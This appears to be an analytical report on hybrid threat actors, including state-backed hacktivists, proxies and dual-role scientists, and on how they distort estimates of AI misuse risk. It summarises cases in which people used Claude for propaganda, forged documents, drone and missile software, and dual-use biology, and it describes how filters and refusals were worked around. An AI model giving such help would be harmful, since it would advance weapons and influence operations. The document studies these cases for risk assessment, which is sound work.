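Prosecutors allege that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, "founded, funded, and directed" the first group, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR). Someone using a name linked to at least one GRU officer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. The GRU also paid for subscriptions to services that carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites with traffic until they fail. At times, CARR had more than 100 members, some of them minors.

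The group still chose many of its victims by chance. The FBI, CISA and NSA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* reports that CARR and similar groups usually search the internet for the control screens of industrial equipment and try default or weak passwords. Once in, they change whatever settings they find and record a video. They often look up the company only afterwards, and sometimes name the wrong one.

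The second group, NoName057(16), got nearly everything from the state. US agencies believe it began as a covert project inside an organisation set up in 2018 on the orders of Russia's president, officially to monitor young people's safety online. The organisation's staff developed the group's attack software, DDoSia, paid for its servers, ran its Telegram channels and picked the targets. Volunteers around the world contributed their computers. The group published a daily leaderboard and paid the top volunteers in cryptocurrency. Volunteers needed only to install a program, so the state had turned people with almost no skill into useful attackers without AI.

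Hakmeh and colleagues nevertheless list both groups as ideological hacktivists (activists who hack for a cause) who are primarily self-directed and under low to medium state control. That description is hard to reconcile with the American allegations. It may fit the volunteers better than the people who ran the groups, since a volunteer in Spain or Poland who downloads DDoSia out of conviction receives only a list of target websites from Moscow.

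CARR claimed hundreds of attacks, and prosecutors say some did real damage. They say it spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water in several American states and, in November 2024, spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and set off an ammonia leak at a plant in Los Angeles. Uren (2025), in *Dumb and Dumber*, points out that the water would not fill an Olympic swimming pool and that the indictment lists the damage at the meat plant as "more than $5,000". The group also attacked a car wash in Florida and a fountain in the Netherlands. The FBI and its partners say that such groups regularly exaggerate or invent their successes, and that the most common effect is that operators temporarily lose their view of their equipment. As of December 2025, the attacks had injured nobody. An analyst who counted the group's Telegram posts would badly overestimate its ability, but the group can't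 be dismissed, because its members tampered with occupied factories without understanding what the controls did.

The GRU was apparently disappointed too, as its handler complained that the website attacks did no damage and the agency stopped paying for them. According to the FBI, CISA and NSA, CARR's administrators were unhappy with the GRU's support by late September 2024. They and an administrator from NoName formed a new group, Z-Pentest, without the GRU. It mostly dropped DDoS attacks and specialised in breaking into industrial control systems. However, the Justice Department treats Z-Pentest as another name for CARR, so the two groups may not have separated as fully as the agencies suggest.

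### Pro-Iran groups in the 2026 war

Iran's supporters in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel were more numerous, and most had looser ties to the state. *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026), by the security company DomainTools, profiles 20 groups that shared target lists and promoted one another on Telegram, often claiming attacks within hours of battlefield events. DomainTools found no single chain of command. It thinks many of the groups receive some mix of support, direction, encouragement and tolerance from Iran, but can't say how much of each.

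The 313 Team, which presents itself as part of the Iraqi resistance, shows that a group may need little from a patron. In May 2026 it disrupted websites and update services for Ubuntu, a free operating system that many companies' servers run on. The group said it carried out the attack with Beamed, a DDoS service that anyone can rent. Iran may have encouraged the attack, but DomainTools cites no evidence that Iran ordered or paid for it.

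Handala looks more closely tied to Iran. It steals and publishes data, intimidates named people, and has recently used wipers, which are programs that destroy data. Its operations closely match Iran's aims, though nobody has confirmed a formal command relationship. Iran may supply tools to groups like these. Health-ISAC cites reports from 2025 that Iranian state hackers were giving hacktivists tools, techniques and other resources.

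The coalition also included groups with little natural loyalty to Tehran. One was NoName, apparently a Russian creation. Another was the Cyber Jihad Movement, whose Sunni jihadist supporters have historically been hostile to Iran's side. Iran could benefit from these groups' attacks but had no obvious way to stop them.

DomainTools warns against treating a claim on Telegram as proof of an intrusion. A flood of traffic can take a website down without anyone getting inside, and a sample of leaked data may come from an old breach. By that standard, most of what these groups announced was disruption or publicity.

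The water attacks attributed to CyberAv3ngers were more serious. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint said in Security Management's *Hacktivism Evolves from Digital Defacer into Asymmetric Warfare Threat Actor* that in 2026 the group exploited the small computers that control equipment in American water systems. He said that incidents in Minnesota and elsewhere forced utilities to operate by hand and caused flooding and a loss of pressure. Gray describes the group as linked to Iran, and Health-ISAC reports a suspected association with Iran's military. If CyberAv3ngers is a military unit posing as activists, it isn't a proxy, and analysts should expect it to follow orders much more closely than the 313 Team does.

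### A radio station in Bangui

Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, is a proxy that outlived the organisation that set it up. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner found that Wagner created and funded it in 2017. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian speaker in the city who used Claude to produce the station's daily political content (GTG-04001). Anthropic links this person to Politology, a Wagner influence branch. Analysts believe the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, took control of Politology in late 2023, a few months after Wagner's mutiny.

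Russia supplied the political line and, through its state media, material and training. The operator traded the station's airtime for places on a journalism course run by the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya. The station contributed a local name, Central African staff and a frequency that people already listened to, which made Russian messages sound like domestic news. To enforce loyalty, the operator had Claude score staff members' articles, recommend whom to dismiss, and draft contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral name.

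Claude therefore helped the patron control its proxies as well as produce propaganda. One person could check every journalist's work against Moscow's line, a job that would otherwise have taken an editor or a political officer. The operator also used Claude to track opposition politicians and forge government documents. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, and the operator switched to anonymous sources.

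Anthropic calls this a Russian state-directed operation, which would put it near "state-ordered" on Healey's scale. The broadcasts are well established. The station carried the content daily, and local news outlets picked some of it up. It is unknown whether the content changed anyone's mind.

### Does a patron make a proxy more dangerous?

Patrons clearly made some of these groups more dangerous. Belan might have been in an American prison instead of inside Yahoo's network if the FSB had not protected him. Many of NoName's volunteers could have done little more than post slogans without DDoSia.

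But states also restrain their proxies, and sometimes arrest them. In January 2022 the FSB raided the homes of 14 alleged members of REvil, a ransomware gang that Hakmeh and colleagues list among Russia's tolerated criminals. The FSB said it acted at the request of the United States. Russian courts later convicted several of them, mainly of offences involving payment cards. The FSB evidently knew where to find the gang and could act when it wanted to. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the raids, and its cooperation with the United States on cybercrime soon collapsed.

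Such arrests are rare. Maurer found in 2018 that Russia had prosecuted hackers only in a few isolated cases. Russia arrested one of the two FSB officers from the Yahoo case, but for treason. The usual restraint is the rule against attacking Russian and allied targets, which doesn't protect victims elsewhere. A patron restrains a proxy to protect the patron's own interests, so an analyst can count on the restraint only where an attack would also hurt the patron.

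CARR's history is a better test because the GRU stopped backing the group. If the GRU had been the main source of danger, the group's members should have become less harmful after it left. Instead, some of them moved from overloading websites to tampering with machinery. The split did not cause this change, because CARR had begun attacking industrial controls in late 2023, while the GRU was still paying for other attacks. The GRU also doesn't seem to have been restraining the group, since it complained that the attacks did too little. It may have made little difference either way to attacks that need only a scanner and a default password.

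Analysts can also mistake independent groups for state proxies. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) argues that state backing is likely under much narrower conditions than people usually assume. Many of the pro-Iran groups could have acted out of conviction or a wish for attention. Treating them as Iranian agents would overstate their resources and Tehran's ability to stop them.

Capable models may change what proxies need from their state patrons. Anthropic lists a lone hacktivist with stolen access keys among attackers whose campaigns against many victims would previously have needed a team. A model can replace some of the tools, training and labour that a patron used to provide, but it can't protect a proxy from arrest. If a group like CARR had a model that could explain what each setting on a water pump does, it would depend on the GRU mainly for protection, and the GRU would lose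 much of its hold over the group. An assessor could correctly class the group's members as novices by skill, but would be wrong to assume that they feared the police.

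## Scientists and weapons engineers with both civilian and military ties

A hacker can easily use professional skills outside work, but a virologist also needs pathogens, equipment and a safe laboratory, which mostly belong to universities, companies and governments. Nerve agents and nuclear material are at least as hard to get. We should therefore expect fewer freelancers in these fields than in hacking, and more people who fit more than one actor category while working inside an institution.

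The few well-known cases fit this expectation. In most, someone used a state's materials for a purpose the state had apparently not chosen. In one, the state hid its purpose from its own scientists.

### State weapons used for private ends

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. He had also worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each posting, and could not give a good reason. Prosecutors thought his main motive was professional, because he had spent more than 20 years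 on anthrax vaccines and feared that the programme would close. The attacks revived it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

If the FBI was right, Ivins had a state's skill and materials but a private motive. In the early years, investigators did not know whether they were looking for a government, a terrorist group or one person. The powder did not match what state weapons programmes produce, and the letters read as if Islamist extremists had written them, so neither clue pointed to a government vaccine researcher.

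No court tested the case against Ivins, and two later reviews found the science less conclusive than investigators had suggested. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the genetic evidence was consistent with Ivins' flask, but the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising separately in another laboratory. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit for Congress, found the genetic tests generally sound but criticised the FBI for not measuring how uncertain the results were. Neither review took a position on Ivins' guilt.

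Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014) reports that an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody ran them. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone. Ivins' lawyer, Paul Kemp, said investigators had shown only that his client worked some unexplained overtime, and that many scientists doubted one person had enough time to make the powder. The National Academies did agree with the FBI about the strain, which researchers kept in laboratories, so whoever sent the letters probably had access to a laboratory's stock. That person could still have been working for a government or a terrorist group.

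In 1995 the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi and his secretary died in Moscow after someone put a military nerve agent in his office. Leonid Rink, a chemist at a state institute that worked on such agents, told investigators that he had sold some. In 2007 a Russian court convicted one of Kivelidi's former business associates of the murder, which he denied. On this account, a private killer needed someone to sell him the agent, but no knowledge of chemistry. An analyst who assumed that only states could use nerve agents would have overlooked him.

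Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium for nuclear weapons, sold state technology on a far larger scale. According to the Arms Control Association, he first built his smuggling network to supply that programme. A Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005) says Pakistan's move to a better centrifuge left him with surplus parts for the old one. He exported parts through many of the channels he had used for imports. According to the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), the network gave Iran and Libya centrifuge parts and designs, and also gave Libya nuclear weapon designs.

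It is still unclear how far Khan acted for himself. He confessed in 2004 but later said he had not done so freely. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan's government was slow to admit the transfers but quickly denied any official part in them. A thesis by Christopher Clary, reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that Khan was a rogue actor, because the sales brought Pakistan too little to justify the danger. This assumes that officials weighed the risks and benefits for the whole country, which they may not have done. If Clary is right, Khan was moonlighting, and a threat to retaliate against Pakistan would have worked only if it had led Pakistan to discover and stop the sales. If some officials approved the sales, Khan was closer to a state salesman.

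### Scientists who did not know

Biopreparat was a Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers to develop and produce biological weapons. Most of the staff believed they were doing basic or defensive research, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report. Ken Alibek, its second in command before he defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted into an inner circle.

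A threat model normally includes the attacker's motive, but most of Biopreparat's scientists had no wish to build weapons. The people who planned the programme did, and they drew much of the skill they needed from scientists who didn't know about the plan. An investigator who questioned one of these scientists could have received an honest but completely misleading answer.

### Five biology cases from 2026

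Anthropic mentions Biopreparat because it faced a similar uncertainty about some of its own users. It describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons but could also lead to vaccines or drugs. It does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them at risk.

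| Subject | Institution | Purpose, as far as known | Claude's help | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Apparently civilian researchers, with work planned at a military research institute | To study changes that make the virus more harmful, which could also help vaccine research | Filters blocked the grant application; Claude later edited research documents | Whether anyone meant to make a weapon |
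| Bird flu | A credible research setting, probably with access to virus samples | To study how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease | Limited: mostly clerical help with planning, data and writing, from weak models | Whether the planned experiments took place |
| The smallpox family of viruses | A state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities | To study how the viruses evade immunity, with a stated focus on weakening them | Wrote a complete grant application in about an hour | Whether anyone funded or began the work |
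| Venoms | A state-supported research programme | To find painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs | Helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Whether anyone wanted the harmful compounds it could also produce |
| Toxins | A national public research programme | Mostly medical, according to the researcher | Helped with computer-based redesign and progress reports | Why the researcher wanted the reports to be vague about the agents |

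The first case most obviously mixes civilian and military work. The virus proposal involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the institute was military. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that this combination was concerning but that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The project apparently went beyond a funding proposal, because the group later asked Claude to edit research documents. These described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, which could be accurate or could make the work sound safer than it was.

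Outside experts read the cases differently. Volz reports that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before release, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the cases as evidence that bad actors were secretly using advanced models to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

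Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes a more cautious view from Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. He said the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. He said it was impossible to tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know the scientists' publications, funders and institutions, and whether the country had an active weapons programme.

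The published evidence fits Koblentz's reading better. Weber says Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons, and he may know more about the countries involved. But nothing in the five cases, which were chosen because they raised concern, identifies a weapons developer. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses, so a link to such an institution is weak evidence of a weapons project.

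The scientists also hid who or where they were, which looks more suspicious. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but said that scientists might want the best tools for their careers. Claude is not available in their countries, so even a scientist with innocent aims would have to hide their identity or location to use it.

Blocking a country makes secrecy a worse clue to what its scientists are doing, because honest laboratories there may also hide their identity. Suppose one in 100 laboratories doing such research secretly serves a weapons programme and always hides its identity. If the country is not blocked and only 5 per cent of honest laboratories hide, a laboratory that hides has about a 1 in 6 chance of serving the weapons programme. If the country is blocked and 80 per cent of honest laboratories hide as a result, that chance is only about 1 in 80.

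### Drones and rockets

A user's purpose is usually clearer in conventional weapons work, because someone who wants software to guide a rocket has to describe how the rocket flies. It can still be hard to tell who the user is and whom they work for.

Anthropic found a Russian team (GTG-27005) using Claude to develop a swarm of armed drones. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and attack them without human approval. It tested some of the software on real circuit boards and set its practice missions in Ukraine. Its members were probably freelancers who did both civilian and military work. Eight of the nine accounts linked to them contained only ordinary freelance work, with nothing about weapons.

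The drone team also had ties to a regional university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The team claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other Russian bodies, but Anthropic could not verify the claim. If it is true, the team members were contractors with a state client. If not, they may have been developing a weapon hoping to sell it, much as i-Soon's employees sometimes hacked first and looked for a buyer later. Developing drone software takes little special equipment, so this case resembles the hacking cases more than the biological cases do.

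A purchase can also have a hidden military purpose. In another of Anthropic's cases (GTG-27006), a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for foreign goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. One order was supposedly for biomedical research, and the same manager was also arranging to build a hospital for a National Guard unit. Each request for a price or supplier looked ordinary, and Anthropic could not confirm the final customer for some orders.

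A weapons cell in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) was further along, and was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service.

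Volz infers that the cell belonged to the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia that controls much of northern Yemen, though Anthropic does not name them. If Volz is right, neither "novice" nor "state" describes the cell well. The Houthis hold territory and have fired missiles at other countries, but most governments do not recognise them as Yemen's government. The cell could build and launch a rocket but relied on a commercial model for much of the software, so its skill was closer to that of the half-trained attacker who lacks the expertise for one part of a task.

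### The expert with a laboratory

An expert who works in a suitable laboratory is easy to miss because none of the usual thresholds describes this kind of actor. An established virologist is not a novice, and has colleagues, equipment and perhaps the pathogen. Anthropic's upper threshold describes a well-resourced team, but a single scientist may already be the rare specialist such a team lacks, and may use an institution's expensive equipment without raising millions of dollars or recruiting anyone.

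The usual categories also lead assessors to misjudge motives. Ivins, if he was guilty, was not carrying out government policy, but an assessor who sees a government laboratory may assume that the government decides how to use it and fears retaliation. Most of Biopreparat's staff would have considered themselves civilian biologists, a label from which an assessor may infer a peaceful purpose.

Colleagues may not be able to correct these mistakes. People around Ivins saw him as a harmless eccentric, according to the expert panel described in CBS News' *Panel*. At Biopreparat, most colleagues in a laboratory held the same false belief about its purpose. A scientist's intentions can also change halfway through a project, after colleagues and funders have approved it.

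An AI company sees even less of the context. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. That is a good reason to ask users who they are and what their work is for, but they may not know its real purpose. A Biopreparat scientist could have given a real name, a real institution and a sincere account of defensive research, and the work would still have served a weapons programme.

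Open hostility is also a poor test. Anthropic argues that users who say they want to cause harm are often less sophisticated, since more capable users can present their work as ordinary science. Anthropic designed its biological filters mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. The filters worked as designed, but they did little to impede the venom and toxin projects, in which scientists were working on new compounds.

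### Few, watched and already skilled

A sceptic can reply that such experts are too rare to matter much, that their institutions monitor them, and that they need AI less than anyone else. If so, assessors are right to focus on novices.

Such experts are probably rare. In the anthrax investigation, the FBI looked at more than 1,000 people, but very few had had access to Ivins' flask. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. This is informed opinion, not measurement, but it supports giving experts a lower priority. It doesn't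 justify leaving them out, because the anthrax attacks may have needed only one expert.

The claim that institutions watch their experts is much weaker. The panel that reviewed the Ivins case found that he had a long history of mental illness when Fort Detrick hired him in 1980, and that this would have disqualified him from the clearance he needed to work with anthrax. He had named a former psychiatrist on his forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The military granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters. CBS News reports that the army did not revoke his access to the strain until November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house, and that periodic rechecks became compulsory only in 2009.

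The panel worked backwards from a man the FBI had already blamed, which can make warning signs look more obvious than they were. Suspicion also fell on Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the laboratory, who had had access to the same strain and seemed to know how someone might spread anthrax by post. Investigators' interest in him was widely known by August 2002, but they later ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. Better vetting might have stopped Ivins, but checking only skill and access would also make many innocent experts look suspicious.

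Supervision works only if the supervisors want to prevent the harm. Biopreparat's managers watched their scientists closely enough to hide the programme's purpose from them. In Khan's case, Pakistan either failed to notice years of nuclear sales or had officials who allowed them. The checks at Fort Detrick have become stricter since 2001, but that is little evidence of how well laboratories are supervised in countries where outsiders can't inspect the rules.

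The sceptic's third point is partly right. Ivins (if guilty), Khan and Rink did not need AI, because they already had the material, which was the hard part to get. A model could have done little for someone who already had anthrax and the equipment to use it. Anthropic does not treat its five biological cases as evidence that Claude is currently bringing biological attacks closer. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but got limited help, partly because filters on the stronger models left only weaker ones available. Writing a grant application in an hour saves a scientist time, but it is not evidence that the experiments would work.

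Experts seem to gain more from AI outside their own speciality, as some of the specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview reported. The users who built weapons with Claude mostly fit this pattern. According to Anthropic, they already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware, and used the model for software. This help can be useful and hard to take back. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemen cell's accounts, the cell had built a set of simulation tools that could run offline without Claude.

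## What hybrids do to the risk estimate

An attacker who already has the skill and the material can add a lot to total risk but little to marginal risk, because a new model gives them little they don't already have. Other hybrids gain more from a model than any novice does. Leaving hybrids out can therefore make an estimate of marginal risk too low or too high, and we can work out which with simple arithmetic.

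### The standard sum

For each category of attacker, assessors can estimate the expected number of successful attacks in a year as

number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt

and then add up the categories. To get risk, they multiply each category's successes by the average harm of one success before adding. Marginal risk is the total with the new model minus the total without it.

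*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to compare AI companies' thresholds, but combines the first two terms into a yearly volume of attacks. It notes that AI can change any of the terms. A model may enable more attacks, make each one more likely to succeed, or make successful attacks more damaging.

Uplift trials mostly measure the odds, which can be a poor guide to the rest of the risk estimate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give phishing as an example. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports that year. Writing the emails may not have been what held phishers back, or criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. Those models were also much weaker than today's.

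The number of attempts is hard to estimate because it depends on people whom assessors can't question. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a guide to judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, points out that this likelihood depends partly on attackers' skills, resources and intentions, which are hard to discover.

### How SaferAI fills in the terms

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one of the first attempts to put numbers on every term in a risk estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, each with its own attacker, target and method. They took the attackers from RAND's five tiers.

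| Tier | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3 | Flooding websites with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small power utility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

RAND's tiers describe operations, so the team had to turn them into descriptions of attackers. It defined an OC3 actor as one that carries out operations at OC3 level at most, and it inferred the attacker's intent from the tier and the type of attack. In the resulting models, attackers up to OC3 mostly want money, and those above it want sabotage or secrets. None of the nine models includes state hackers who steal for profit, so the thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges that the FBI blames on North Korea would not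 fit any of them.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), counts 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, so SaferAI had good reason to be selective. It favoured combinations that were common in the past and dropped those that seemed unrealistic. Such a filter will tend to remove hybrids, which look odd by design. But at least one state group, the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, still appears among the historical examples for the OC2 criminals who sell stolen passwords.

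In its model of ransomware against small firms, the team started with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. It assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people, that 80 of those groups attacked firms of the right size, and that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data. About ten of the 32 would break in through a software flaw, as the scenario required.

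The team settled on 200 attempts per group per year. Ten people could probably manage about 150, while the number of known successes implied about 350. The team then estimated the chance of success at each of nine steps, from getting in (60 per cent) to encrypting the files (80 per cent), and multiplied these to get an overall chance of 6.4 per cent. A successful attack cost about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The estimated total without AI was therefore 10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

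To add the effect of AI, SaferAI recruited nine cybersecurity experts. It asked them to imagine an AI that could solve a particular hacking problem and all easier ones, and to estimate each term for a gang with access to it. For each estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Ten terms and five levels of AI ability required 50 estimates per expert in each round, so SaferAI used the experts for only one of its nine risk models. For the other eight, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. On the risk model that both Claude and the human experts assessed, Claude's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower.

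The terms that describe attackers' behaviour are the least certain. The team's range for the number of ransomware groups, before any effect of AI, ran from 1 to 40. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and more so as the imagined AI became more capable. The difference may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

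They also found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. If that is right, an analyst can't estimate a hybrid's gain from AI by taking the midpoint between a criminal's gain and a state's.

### One criminal attempt in ten

An invented example shows what a missing hybrid does to the sum. The first version has only the three usual categories.

| Category | Attempts a year | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
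|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Criminals | 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| States | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | | 0.35 | 0.86 |

AI adds 0.51 successful attacks a year, or about one every two years. States account for only 0.01 of the 0.51 because they rarely attack, so an assessor with these figures would reasonably focus on novices and criminals.

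Now suppose that state-trained people make one in ten of the criminal attempts, and that they succeed 30 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent of the time with it.

| Category | Attempts a year | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary criminals | 9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
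| State-trained criminals | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| States | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | | 0.63 | 1.31 |

The number of attempts is unchanged, but expected successes without AI are 80 per cent higher. AI adds 0.68 expected successes a year, a third more than in the first version. One attempt a year by state-trained criminals adds more expected successes than all 100 novice attempts, with or without AI.

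But the ratio of successful attacks with AI to those without it falls from about 2.5 in the first version to about 2.1 in the second. A developer that reported only this ratio would make its model look safer by including the most skilled criminals, even though the model leads to more additional attacks in the second version.

### When hybrids lower the marginal risk

The result depends on how often the hybrids attack and how much AI helps them.

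| Version | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hybrids | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Hybrids attempt one attack a year | 0.63 | 1.31 | 0.68 |
| A patron cuts this to 0.25 a year | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| One attempt a year, but AI doesn't improve their odds | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| AI improves their odds and raises their attempts to 1.5 a year | 0.63 | 1.56 | 0.93 |

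If a patron holds the hybrids to one attempt every four years, and the other criminals still make their nine attempts a year, marginal risk is almost the same as with no hybrids. The hybrids replaced one ordinary criminal attempt a year, to which AI would have added 0.03 successes. AI adds 0.2 successes per hybrid attempt, so the break-even rate is 0.15 hybrid attempts a year, or about one every seven years. Hybrids raise marginal risk if they attack more often than that and lower it if they attack less often.

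A patron may not hold its proxies to so few attempts, since patrons restrain proxies mostly to protect themselves. Moonlighters have no such supervision, and they have a reason to continue as long as theft pays.

If AI doesn't improve the hybrids' odds, marginal risk is lower than in the first version, but total risk is still higher. Bruce Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters, was an attacker of this kind. A government deciding how to guard its laboratories should worry a great deal about such a person, but a company deciding whether to release a model has less reason to. AI probably does improve hackers' odds, because the experienced people in the trial by Yu and colleagues did far better with an AI agent than without one.

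The last row of the table allows for people who attack more often because their odds have improved. Most estimates treat the two terms separately. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although one would expect better odds to attract more attackers. Their approach still lets estimators raise each term separately. In the model of ransomware against small firms, Claude's estimate of the most likely number of groups rose from the baseline of 10 to about 12 with the best AI of late 2025, and to about 18 with an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks the team used.

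### Repairing the sum with an average

An assessor who knows a broad category's true average chance of success can get the correct total without a separate row for hybrids. The first version of the example was wrong because it gave all criminals the skill of a typical criminal. The average chance of success across the ten attempts is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.048, without AI and 0.095 with it. If we put those figures in the criminals' row, we get 0.48 and 0.95 successes, and the totals are again 0.63 and 1.31.

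The repair also assumes that skill and attempt rate are unrelated within the category. If they are related, the sum needs another term:

expected successes = N × (average attempts × average chance + covariance)

N is the number of actors. The covariance is the average of each actor's attempts multiplied by that actor's chance of success, minus the product of average attempts and average chance of success. It is positive if the more skilled actors attack more often, negative if they attack less often, and zero if attempts and chance of success have no linear relation.

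Suppose nine of ten criminals are ordinary and each make one attempt a year, while a patron restricts the tenth, who is state-trained, to 0.25 attempts a year. The average is then 0.925 attempts, and the average chance of success is still 0.048. Multiplying the two averages together and then by ten gives 0.44 successes a year without AI. The true figure is 9 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.26, so the averages overstate the danger by about 70 per cent. If the state-trained criminal is instead a moonlighter who makes three attempts a year, the averages give 0.58 successes, but the true figure is 1.08.

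An assessor can avoid the problem by averaging over attempts rather than people, which gives more weight to people who attack often. But the assessor then has to know who makes the attempts, and the actor category was supposed to make that unnecessary.

A similar error can affect the estimated chance of success. Suppose the attack in the example has three steps. Ordinary criminals complete each one about 27 per cent of the time and state-trained criminals about 67 per cent of the time, so their overall chances are 0.02 and 0.3, as before. The average chance at each step is 31 per cent. Multiplying three of these averages gives 0.03, well below the true average of 0.048, because the same skilled people tend to succeed at every step.

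Estimators can correct for this by considering, at each step, only the attackers who got through the previous ones, since skilled people make up a growing share of those who remain. SaferAI asks its experts to assume that the previous step succeeded, but an expert who pictures one standard OC3 gang throughout will probably not make the adjustment. Anterola and colleagues use a similar chain of steps, but they don't vary the chances by the attacker's tier, and they state that they neglect correlation between the steps.

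### When the baseline already includes hybrids

Some baselines count harm rather than attackers. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on surveys of victims, who report a moonlighter's theft along with everyone else's. The total therefore already includes the harm hybrids cause, and adding it again would count it twice.

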